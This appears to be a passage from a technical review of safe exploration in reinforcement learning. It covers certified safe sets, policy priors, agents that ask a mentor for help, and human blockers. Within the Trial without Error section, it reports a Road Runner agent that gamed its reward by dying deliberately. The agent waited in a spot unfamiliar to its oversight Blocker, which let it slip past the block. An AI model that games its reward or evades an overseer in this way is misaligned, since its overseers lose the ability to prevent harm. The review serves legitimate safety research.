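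Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover with terrain data from Mars. The rover had 15,000 steps to explore a 2 km by 1 km area divided into 20-metre squares. It could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, using the entropy of its height map.

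| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the average model did just as badly. No policy could guarantee that the rover would return.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

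Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplify the problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't know which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value, r(s), which must be at least some threshold h, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the safe set only if it meets three conditions:

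- **Safe.** The data imply that the state's safety value is at least h.
- **Reachable.** The agent can get there in one action from a state already in the set.
- **Returnable.** From there, the agent can get back to the set along a path of safe states, however long.

A storeroom may be safe, but the robot can't reach it safely if it lies beyond a stairwell. An empty cupboard may be both safe and reachable, but the robot can't return from it if the door locks.

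The returnability requirement also excludes some good states. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent would refuse both doors even if it knew which one led to Heaven. Similarly, a robot would never leave its shipping crate if its safe set contained only the crate.

### The expansion rule

To certify a state that it hasn't visited, the agent needs an assumption that connects this state to others. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Let l(s′) be the lower confidence bound on the safety value at a state s′ in the safe set, and d(s, s′) the distance between the two states. Then

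r(s) ≥ r(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L × d(s, s′).

The first inequality follows from the limit on how fast the value can change, and the second from the confidence bound. The agent can therefore certify s as safe if

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose the delivery robot is exploring a yard with uneven ground. Its safety value is how much steeper the ground could get before the robot tipped over, so the threshold is 0. If the lower bound where it stands is 0.5 and L is 2 per metre, it can certify everything within 0.5/2 = 0.25 metres. If it moves 0.25 metres and the lower bound there is again 0.5, it can certify another 0.25 metres. If the margin instead falls by 2 per metre, it is zero at the new position, and the robot goes no further in that direction.

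The spacing of the states also matters. If the points on the robot's map are one metre apart, it needs a lower bound of at least 2 to certify the next point. With a bound of 0.5, it would never move, even if the whole yard were safe.

SafeMDP gets its confidence bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state, with smaller margins near states the agent has measured. To decide where to measure next, the agent lists its "expanders", the safe states where a favourable measurement would let it certify more states as safe. It then takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest confidence interval. It stops when there are no expanders left or when all their intervals are narrow enough.

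### Why every visited state is safe

The proof is a short induction. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, write it out for a newer algorithm with the same expansion rule:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains the true safety value, for all states and all times at once. The rest of the proof assumes that this is the case.
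2. The states in the first set are safe by assumption.
3. Suppose every state certified so far is safe. The agent adds a new state s only if l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ in the set. By the two inequalities above, r(s) is then at least h, so s is safe too.
4. The agent moves only between certified states, so every state it visits is safe.

The δ covers the whole run, however long. The proof doesn't require the agent to find every safe state, so it also holds for an agent that never leaves its initial safe set.

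Step 3 fails if L is too small. Suppose the designer sets L to 1 in the yard when the true value is 2. With a lower bound of 0.5, the robot certifies everything within half a metre, but the margin there could be as low as 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5.

No value of L is large enough at the edge of a staircase. The floor is flat right up to the edge, so a robot that measures slope gets no warning. If the robot has a sensor that measures distance to the nearest edge, the designer can avoid this problem by using that distance as the safety value instead. It changes by at most one metre per metre travelled, so L is 1.

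A mistake in the first set breaks step 2. If a designer lists a patch of thin ice as safe, the robot may drive onto it before taking any measurements. SafeMDP limits how far this mistake spreads. It initially assumes only that the listed states are at or above the threshold, and a lower bound equal to the threshold is too low to certify any other state as safe.

The return path depends on a third assumption, that the agent knows where its actions lead. If the map omits a self-locking door, the robot may go through and be unable to get back, even if every state on the far side is safe, as the theorem guarantees.

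### SafeMDP on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the threshold at 25° to be cautious. The area contained a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. They gave each method 525 iterations, or until its first unsafe action:

- SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area that it could safely reach, without an unsafe action.
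- A version that ignored returnability quickly got stuck in a state with no safe way to its next target.
- A version that ignored the safety threshold crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe action.
- A rover that moved at random also attempted one, after some exploration.
- A version that didn't look for expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

This is good evidence that the agent needs both safety and returnability, but the test didn't use the version of the algorithm that the theorem covers. The rover certified squares directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to find expanders. The confidence intervals were also much narrower than the theorem requires. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula would have made them more than 300 times as wide by the last iteration. Turchetta and colleagues chose narrower intervals to show that the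 rover could stay safe in practice with less caution. They aimed for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run.

### When L is too large

Since a low L is dangerous, a designer might choose a very high one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) measures the drawback of doing so. In its problem, the agent knows which states violate the constraints but not exactly where its actions lead. For every state and action, the designer supplies a set of possible next states that must include the true one. L now limits how much the outcomes of two similar actions in similar states can differ.

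Their algorithm, SEE, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest "feasible zone", a set of state-action pairs from which no possible outcome violates a constraint or leads out of the zone.
2. Try everything in the zone. Then use L to rule out possible outcomes elsewhere that are inconsistent with the results.

Ruling out bad outcomes can enlarge the safe zone, which gives the agent more to try. The process ends when the agent can rule out nothing more and the zone stops growing. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it. Methods of this type therefore need some form of continuity.

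In one test, the agent pushed an object along a line and had to keep its position and speed within limits. The true L was 1.73.

| L used by the agent | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of about 10% did no lasting harm, but an overestimate of 16% stopped exploration almost completely. For a pendulum, the agent found 52% of the zone with the default settings but only 8.6% after Yang and colleagues raised L from 3 to 4. For a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, it found 96%. The agent never violated a constraint in any of the three tasks.

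In the first two tests, the agent also had an exact model of a small region around the resting position. Without this model, the agent in the first test found only 0.04% of the zone.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high L and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable solution, but never below the true value. But the zone also grows when L falls below the true value, so the designer can't tell from its growth when to stop. They also suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in existing data. This is risky if the data come only from safe places, because the changes may be steeper near the danger.

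### Learning from a similar place

An agent can also generalise between distant states that have similar dynamics. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The ropes are far apart, but each step has the same effect on both.

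The designer tells the agent which state-action pairs are similar and which of their outcomes match. For example, "one step further along the practice rope" matches "one step further along the real rope". The designer also supplies a limit, Δ, on the total difference between the probabilities of matching outcomes. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is 0, and everything the agent learns on one applies to the other. Similarly, the delivery robot could practise on a ramp beside a soft mat before using a similar ramp beside a stairwell.

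Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) handles actions with random outcomes, whereas SafeMDP and SEE assume that each action has one fixed outcome. The agent knows the rewards, and negative rewards mark dangerous actions. It doesn't know which harmless-looking actions lead to a position where every option is dangerous, such as losing balance on a rope. The agent therefore looks for a closed set of safe actions, meaning that no possible outcome takes it out of the set.

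ASE also uses reward to guide exploration. The agent plans an optimistic route to its goal and follows it once it can show that the route is safe. Until then, it looks for safe actions elsewhere that are analogous to the uncertain ones on the route. For example, a robot that needs only the ramp to reach its goal doesn't have to explore the rest of the building first.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They contrast this with a guarantee that each step is safe with high probability. If every step carried the same small, independent risk, the agent would eventually fail. They also bound the number of steps on which the agent does significantly worse than the best safe policy. This benchmark excludes "safe islands", areas where the agent could stay safe but from which it could not safely return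 to the starting set.

This guarantee requires strong assumptions. The agent must start with a safe set in which it can move freely, and it must be able to travel fairly quickly between an uncertain action and its safe counterpart. The number of samples needed depends on τ, the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome, because a closed set has to contain even the rarest outcomes. If τ is 1%, the agent needs to try an action about 690 times to be 99.9% sure of seeing a given outcome that rare.

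Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two small MDPs. It was either substantially safer than existing algorithms with PAC guarantees or needed substantially fewer samples. It also improved on existing methods that the researchers had modified to be safe.

### Starting from a safe policy

A designer who can't list safe states or analogies may still have a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses such a policy as a backup. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns in episodes with a limit on expected cost. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the backup policy from then on. If the total reaches the limit, the backup policy takes over.

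Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4, ignoring discounting. If it estimates that an action followed by the backup policy would add 5, it may take the action. If the estimate is 7, it has to use the backup policy. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the environment, so the agent can take more actions as its model improves.

The agent learns to rely less on the backup by practising in its own model. A simulated run ends whenever the backup would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would earn from there. It therefore learns to stay within the limit without the backup when doing so earns more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to explore, which expands the set of policies it can use safely.

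Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and that the regret over N episodes grows more slowly than N. They assume that the backup policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers possible. They also assume known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change.

The main simulated tests of SOOPER covered five tasks in which the backup policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five and performed at least as well as every other method that also did. In a later test, a small remote-controlled race car trained with SOOPER had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the backup, and the car stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

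The theorem applies only if the uncertainty estimate covers the model's true error. In these experiments, the estimate came from an ensemble of neural networks. Berger and colleagues found that ensembles can become overconfident in models with a compressed internal state, at least on long predictions. In one test, SOOPER's model worked with compressed camera images and the agent still stayed within the limit, but the test covered only one task, swinging a pole on a cart upright.

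Wendl and colleagues also compare SOOPER with two earlier methods. MASE (Wachi and colleagues, 2023) keeps individual states safe with high probability instead of limiting an expected total. According to Wendl and colleagues, it relies on an emergency stop that works in any state. The delivery robot can stop in a corridor, but perhaps not while sliding down a ramp. ActSafe (2025), from a group that also included As, guarantees safety during learning and a near-optimal policy at the end. It first explores without regard to reward, so it may perform poorly until learning ends.

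### Cheaper certificates and separate phases

Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, has two explicit phases. In the first, the agent expands its certified set and measures both safety and reward. This phase ends when the widest confidence interval for safety in the set is narrow enough. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward without leaving the set.

The algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements. After each measurement, the agent updates running totals for the states within a distance λ. This takes the same time no matter how much data the agent already has, whereas the computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

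The drawback is that a measurement from a distance λ away may be off by L × λ, and more data can't remove this error. The final policy's return is within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where β is the target margin of error and must be greater than L × λ. In the experiments, L was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so this bound is above 16, compared with a largest possible return of 100 if rewards are at most 1.

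The worst-case number of steps is also high. Murali and colleagues' main test used a 20 by 20 grid. With β = 0.1 and their noise settings, the proof allows up to 97 measurements for each of the 400 squares, or 38,800 in total. If every trip took 38 steps, the distance between opposite corners, exploration would take about 1.5 million steps. Murali and colleagues expect exploration to be faster in practice, because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty about neighbouring squares.

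Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a two-phase algorithm by Wachi and Sui (2020) that uses Gaussian processes. On the grid, both earned similar rewards without a safety violation, but CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations and less computing time. On a map of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP certified 674. The figure of 1,979 can't be right for the 40-by-40 grid they describe, which has only 1,600 squares, so their claim of nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful.

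The version of SNO-MDP in this comparison can stop expanding the certified set early, once the best policy for the whole problem leads to states inside that set. Unlike E3's switching test, this rule depends on reward, so a robot already in the best room doesn't have to certify the others.

The methods differ in what the designer has to supply and in whether they separate the phases:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee during learning | Separate phases? |
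|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safe states, where each action leads, how smoothly safety varies | Every visited state is safe | Explores only |
| CoLSafe-MDP | Safe states, where each action leads, L | Every visited state is safe | Yes |
| SEE | Possible outcomes of every action, L | No constraint violations | Explores only |
| ASE | A safe set, rewards, analogies | No dangerous actions | No |
| SOOPER | A safe policy, limits on how fast the environment varies | Expected cost within the limit | No |

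ActSafe also separates the phases. Wendl and colleagues object that an agent with a separate expansion phase has to learn a policy unrelated to its task, which wastes computation and exploration. The criticism is fair if there is only one task. If the designer expects to change the reward function, the agent can reuse the data from a reward-free phase, as in Jin and colleagues' method.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) concludes that an agent that starts with a safe baseline policy needs almost no extra samples to satisfy a safety constraint during reward-free exploration. The earlier example of S-OPS suggests why the increase can be small. There, the agent could run a new policy in half of its episodes, so it would need about twice as many episodes to explore as an agent without a limit. But if the safe policy's expected cost were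 9.9 instead of 4, with the same limit of 10, the agent could explore in only about one episode in 61.

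## Asking a mentor before an unfamiliar action

A designer who relies on a safe set or an escape policy has to describe the dangers before learning starts, whereas a mentor can supply the same knowledge as situations arise. When the agent meets something unfamiliar, it asks the mentor, who shows which action they would take. The agent can then learn to avoid the stairs without ever driving down them. An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its mentor but would save the mentor no work, so the aim is for the agent to ask less and less often while staying almost as safe.

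### Why asking now and then isn't enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that no agent can do this in general. In its model, the agent sees an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability, μ, of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these probabilities across the steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's.

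If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. So unless the agent keeps asking at a constant rate, in some environments it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

To see why, suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, such as a reading of how slippery the floor is, and the robot can go left or right. The proof divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the robot can't use an answer from one section to learn about the others.

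Suppose the robot takes a million steps, its inputs are divided into 10,000 sections, it can ask the mentor 1,000 questions, and the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of input. No wrong action then has a risk above 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the robot has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. It is therefore wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000.

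The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. With too many sections, such as a million, the risks would be so small that even a robot that was wrong at every step would have about a 78% chance of getting through.

An agent can escape the dilemma if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. It must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must meet one of two conditions:

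- **Its Littlestone dimension is finite.** This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, when the learner hears the right answer after every prediction and some policy in the class is always right.
- **Its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smooth.** The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Inputs are smooth if the adversary can choose only their distribution, and can't make any group of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline.

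Suppose the mentor drives down every ramp below some fixed angle, which the robot doesn't know. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1, because none of them takes the steeper of two ramps and refuses the gentler one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep picking a ramp whose angle is still in doubt and declare the robot's prediction wrong. Smooth inputs prevent this, because the adversary can't keep targeting ever narrower ranges of angles. The environments in the impossibility proof meet neither condition, because the mentor's policy needs a separate answer for every section and the number of sections keeps growing.

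### Follow the default learner or ask

The 2024 paper covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, and it left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered this in the paper that introduced the Heaven or Hell problem. Their agent keeps a memory of states in which it has asked for help and repeats these steps:

1. A default learner proposes an action for the current state. This can be any algorithm that predicts the mentor well when mistakes are harmless.
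2. The agent searches its memory for the most similar state in which the mentor took the same action.
3. If that state is within a distance θ, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the memory.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random, to train the default learner. If the state is familiar, it takes the proposed action even when the mentor's answer differs, and uses the answer only for training.

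One suitable default learner gives a weight to each policy in a list that approximates the class. It chooses between actions in proportion to the weights, and after each training answer it reduces the weight of every policy whose action differed from the mentor's.

Suppose θ is 2° and the robot comes to an 11° ramp. The default learner proposes driving down. If the mentor once drove down a 10° ramp, the robot goes ahead. If the only similar ramp in its memory is an 11.5° ramp where the mentor turned back, the robot asks, because the situation is familiar but the memory contains no example of the mentor driving down a similar ramp.

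### Local generalisation

The memory is useful only if an action that was right in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If π_m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

Both terms on the left are chances of avoiding catastrophe in state s, one with the mentor's action for s and the other with the action the mentor would take in s′. If L is 0.01 per degree, using the mentor's action for the 10° ramp on the 11° ramp adds at most one percentage point of risk.

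SafeMDP uses a similar limit on how fast safety can change, but its agent must be given the value of L. Here the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant state in its memory. Some limit of this kind is necessary because, without one, the agent would have to make practically no mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

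Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer measures distance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail under a measure based on size alone, and the designer would need a measure that places the two spots far apart.

### Three reductions

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The figures below are for a million steps, states described by one number, and L and the Littlestone dimension both equal to 1. They leave out constants and logarithms.

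**From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** The proof starts with a learner that receives the mentor's answer at every step and, in this case, makes at most one mistake in the whole run. The agent instead gives the learner an answer with probability k/T at each step, so it asks the mentor for about k training answers in total. This raises the expected number of mistakes by a factor of at most T/k, to at most about 32 when k = 32,000.

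The agent now adds the memory check with θ = 0.001. Any mistake that passes the check adds at most L × θ to the risk of catastrophe, so 32 mistakes add about 3.2% over the run. This added risk falls as runs get longer, to about 0.6% for a billion steps. By comparison, the 2024 algorithm asks about 100,000 questions and adds about 1% to the risk over a million steps.

**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** If R(T) is the bound on the total added risk, then the same algorithm, without any changes, has a regret in the MDP of at most

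(T + 1) × R(T).

Regret here is the difference in total reward between separate runs of the mentor and the agent from the same starting state, so it includes all the reward lost to traps. If an action shifts probability p away from the states the mentor's action would lead to, the agent can lose up to p × T in later reward. If these probabilities add up to R(T) over the run, this loss is at most T × R(T). The remaining R(T) covers reward the agent loses immediately by choosing a worse action than the mentor would have chosen in the same state. In the example, the total is about 32,000, or 0.03 per step.

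Avoiding catastrophe also leads to a high reward. The algorithm never observes the risks, so its bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. One of these definitions counts any failure to reach the storeroom as a catastrophe, even if the robot avoids the stairs by never leaving its charger.

This version of the third reduction requires local generalisation for rewards as well as transitions. Plaut and colleagues use a variant that drops the requirement for rewards in their final theorem. There, the regret and the number of questions both grow as

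T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. They believe this is the first such guarantee for MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets.

### How quickly the agent becomes self-sufficient

Both quantities grow more slowly than T, so the agent eventually asks at a negligible share of steps. "Eventually" can be a very long time:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Share of a million steps | Share of a billion steps |
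|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 39% |

The share falls to 1% after 100 million steps with one dimension and after 10^44 steps with ten. The share is also roughly the reward per step that the agent may lose compared with its mentor.

Doubling the range of states in every direction also multiplies the part of the bound that covers unfamiliar states by 2^n, where n is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions that factor is 1,024, and the bound then allows the agent to ask a question at every step of a million-step run.

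Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. The rates are upper limits, and a robot that keeps to a few familiar routes would ask less. But ten measurements are few for a robot in a building, so the guarantee alone gives its owner little reason to expect that the robot will stop needing the mentor.

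### Doing better than the mentor

A guarantee that compares the agent with its mentor is of little use if the mentor is slow. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret is measured against the best possible policy, even though its mentor, called the advisor, may be far from the best. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, such as entering a trap, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability.

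A porter who never uses the stairs but otherwise wanders at random would qualify as a mentor. If the robot asked this porter what to do at every step, it would stay safe but would also wander at random, so its regret would grow in proportion to the length of the run.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, then picks again. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act.

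The robot can therefore learn from the porter which actions are safe and work out for itself which of them lead to the storeroom fastest.

Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor γ, so the effective length of the run is 1/(1 − γ). Regret grows as this length to the power 3/4, and the number of questions grows as the length to the power 1/4. For a length of a million, regret is about 32,000 and the agent asks only about 32 questions, while Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks 32,000 in one dimension.

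But Kosoy's bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, N, as N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, the regret bound for a length of a million is already a million, the total reward available. The analysis also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor. The algorithm asks so few questions because it starts with a short list of hypotheses that includes the true one. DREEM also needs this assumption, called realisability.

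### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more models of the environment, such as every model whose probabilities a computer program can approximate. The agent ranks the models by the probability it assigns them and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across the models it kept.

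Such an agent would never explore, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that environment. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

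The safety result is that, with high probability, the agent never causes an event that has not happened before. The proof resembles the argument that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, but with the reward reversed:

1. Suppose the robot has never driven down the stairs.
2. There is an imaginary environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot does so and then gives no reward ever again.
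3. This environment fits everything that the robot has seen, so it remains among the models that the robot considers, provided β is high enough.
4. The worst-case value of driving down the stairs is therefore zero. The robot chooses something else or lets the mentor decide.

If the mentor never causes an event that a program of limited complexity could recognise, the event probably never happens. Nobody has to tell the agent that stairs are dangerous, or even define "stairs".

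The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the weight the agent initially gives the imaginary environment. If w is one in a million, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise the weight of the true environment.

The agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent, which has seen the mentor take both actions, learns to take the better one more than half the time. It will avoid an untried action just as strongly even if that action would have led to a better storeroom.

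Cohen and Hutter don't prove anything about how long this takes, and computing the agent's beliefs is infeasible except for very simple classes of models. They also measure performance from the agent's current situation, so their result holds even if the mentor leads the agent into a trap.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds rates. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as some large negative number. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its predicted value falls to −1, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random for short periods, and the agent learns from what happens.

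With this design, the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), whatever the number of dimensions. The random periods still take up a lot of the mentors' time. With γ = 0.9, they put a mentor in control for about 19% of steps around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. The agent is a variant of AIXI, so no computer can run it exactly.

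### A person who watches instead of answering

All of these agents decide for themselves when to ask. In an earlier experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person checked every action instead. The experiment used three Atari games and counted certain outcomes as catastrophes. For about four and a half hours, one researcher watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

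- In Pong, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders the agent had to avoid shooting its own barriers. Neither agent caused a single catastrophe, and both learned to play well.
- In Road Runner, the agent had to avoid losing a life on the first level. The Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means about 100 deaths in a million frames.

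An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats an easy level. The Blocker mostly prevented this until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, a position unlike any in the Blocker's training data. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

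Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. The agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, apparently because they forgot how bad the outcomes were once they stopped experiencing them. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts at forbidden moves stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and had the agent always take its most probable action. This favours freezing the policy after the exploration phase, though freezing doesn't help during that phase.

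They calculated the labour cost as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, human oversight took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). Examples came quickly because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the move, it attempted it only once in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. The overseer therefore has to watch for longer when the agent is more careful. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall off, the estimated oversight time was at least a year.

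Later work on robots has made better use of each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one method treats the moment when a person steps in as a negative reward, and another stores the person's corrections alongside the agent's own experience. In most of these systems, the person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps the person as a backup.

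### What the mentor and the agent have to get right

In the theoretical models, the mentor answers before the next step. Saunders and colleagues' overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels 80 centimetres. This delay is a problem for a robot that can't stop and wait, such as one already sliding down a ramp. At 0.8 seconds each, 32,000 answers take about seven hours and 530,000 take about three working weeks. The demand on the overseer is greater than these totals, because the questions are spread over the whole run and somebody has to be on call throughout. Liaw and Plaut mention this burden as a reason to study agents that abstain instead of asking.

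The mentor also has to act safely. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through a million steps without one is 37%, yet an agent that does equally well has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent when no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. Kosoy's algorithm depends even more on the mentor, because the agent treats any action the mentor might take as safe. If the porter sometimes props open a fire door, the robot may conclude that it can too.

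Asking demands less of the mentor than blocking does. A person who blocks has to recognise every dangerous action in time, including ones no person would think of, whereas a mentor who is asked only has to know one safe thing to do. Cohen and Hutter make this point about complicated sequences of actions, which a mentor might not recognise as dangerous but would never carry out.

The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must recognise unfamiliar situations. If an ordinary door and a self-locking door look the same to the robot's sensors, the measured distance between them is zero, and the robot goes through the self-locking door without asking. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, and they compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

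*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested a simple rule for when to ask for help, using an agent that had learned the wrong goal in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent asked an expert whenever the probability of its preferred action was unusually low compared with training. It always did better with help than without, even when it asked very rarely. But it often began asking repeatedly only after it had made its mistake. In a game this loses some points, but a robot that asks so late may already have caused damage.

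The agent in that test could at least use its training to decide what counted as unusual. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for the general problem, in which the agent trains without any contact with the expert and must then decide when to hand over control in changed environments. Saunders and colleagues (2017) set the standard for any such rule: for every new kind of catastrophe, the system must either block the action itself or make sure a person is watching.

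## People in the environment

In the examples so far, people are outside the robot's environment, where they answer its questions or stop it. If a porter also uses the corridor, the porter becomes part of the environment, and some of the robot's actions affect the porter. The proofs for E3 and DREEM don't exclude environments that contain people, but their premises are much harder to meet in such environments.

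### Hidden states and trials on people

The porter's reaction when the robot comes close depends on how tired they are, whether the robot has bumped into them before, and what colleagues have told them about it. The camera shows none of this, so the porter can react differently even when the image is the same. As with the door that sticks in damp weather, no fixed probability describes how the porter will react.

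A designer can make the hidden part smaller by adding past encounters to the state. But if the robot records only whether each of the last 20 encounters was a near miss, there are more than a million possible histories, and under E3 the robot would have to meet the porter many times after each one.

The robot would also have to try every action on the porter, including driving up fast and braking late. With Kakade's reduced visit count, about 100,000 in the earlier example, it would brake late in front of the porter roughly 100,000 times. The trials would also differ from one another, because the porter would remember earlier ones and start to keep away. If the robot hit the porter, the injury would remain after the episode ended.

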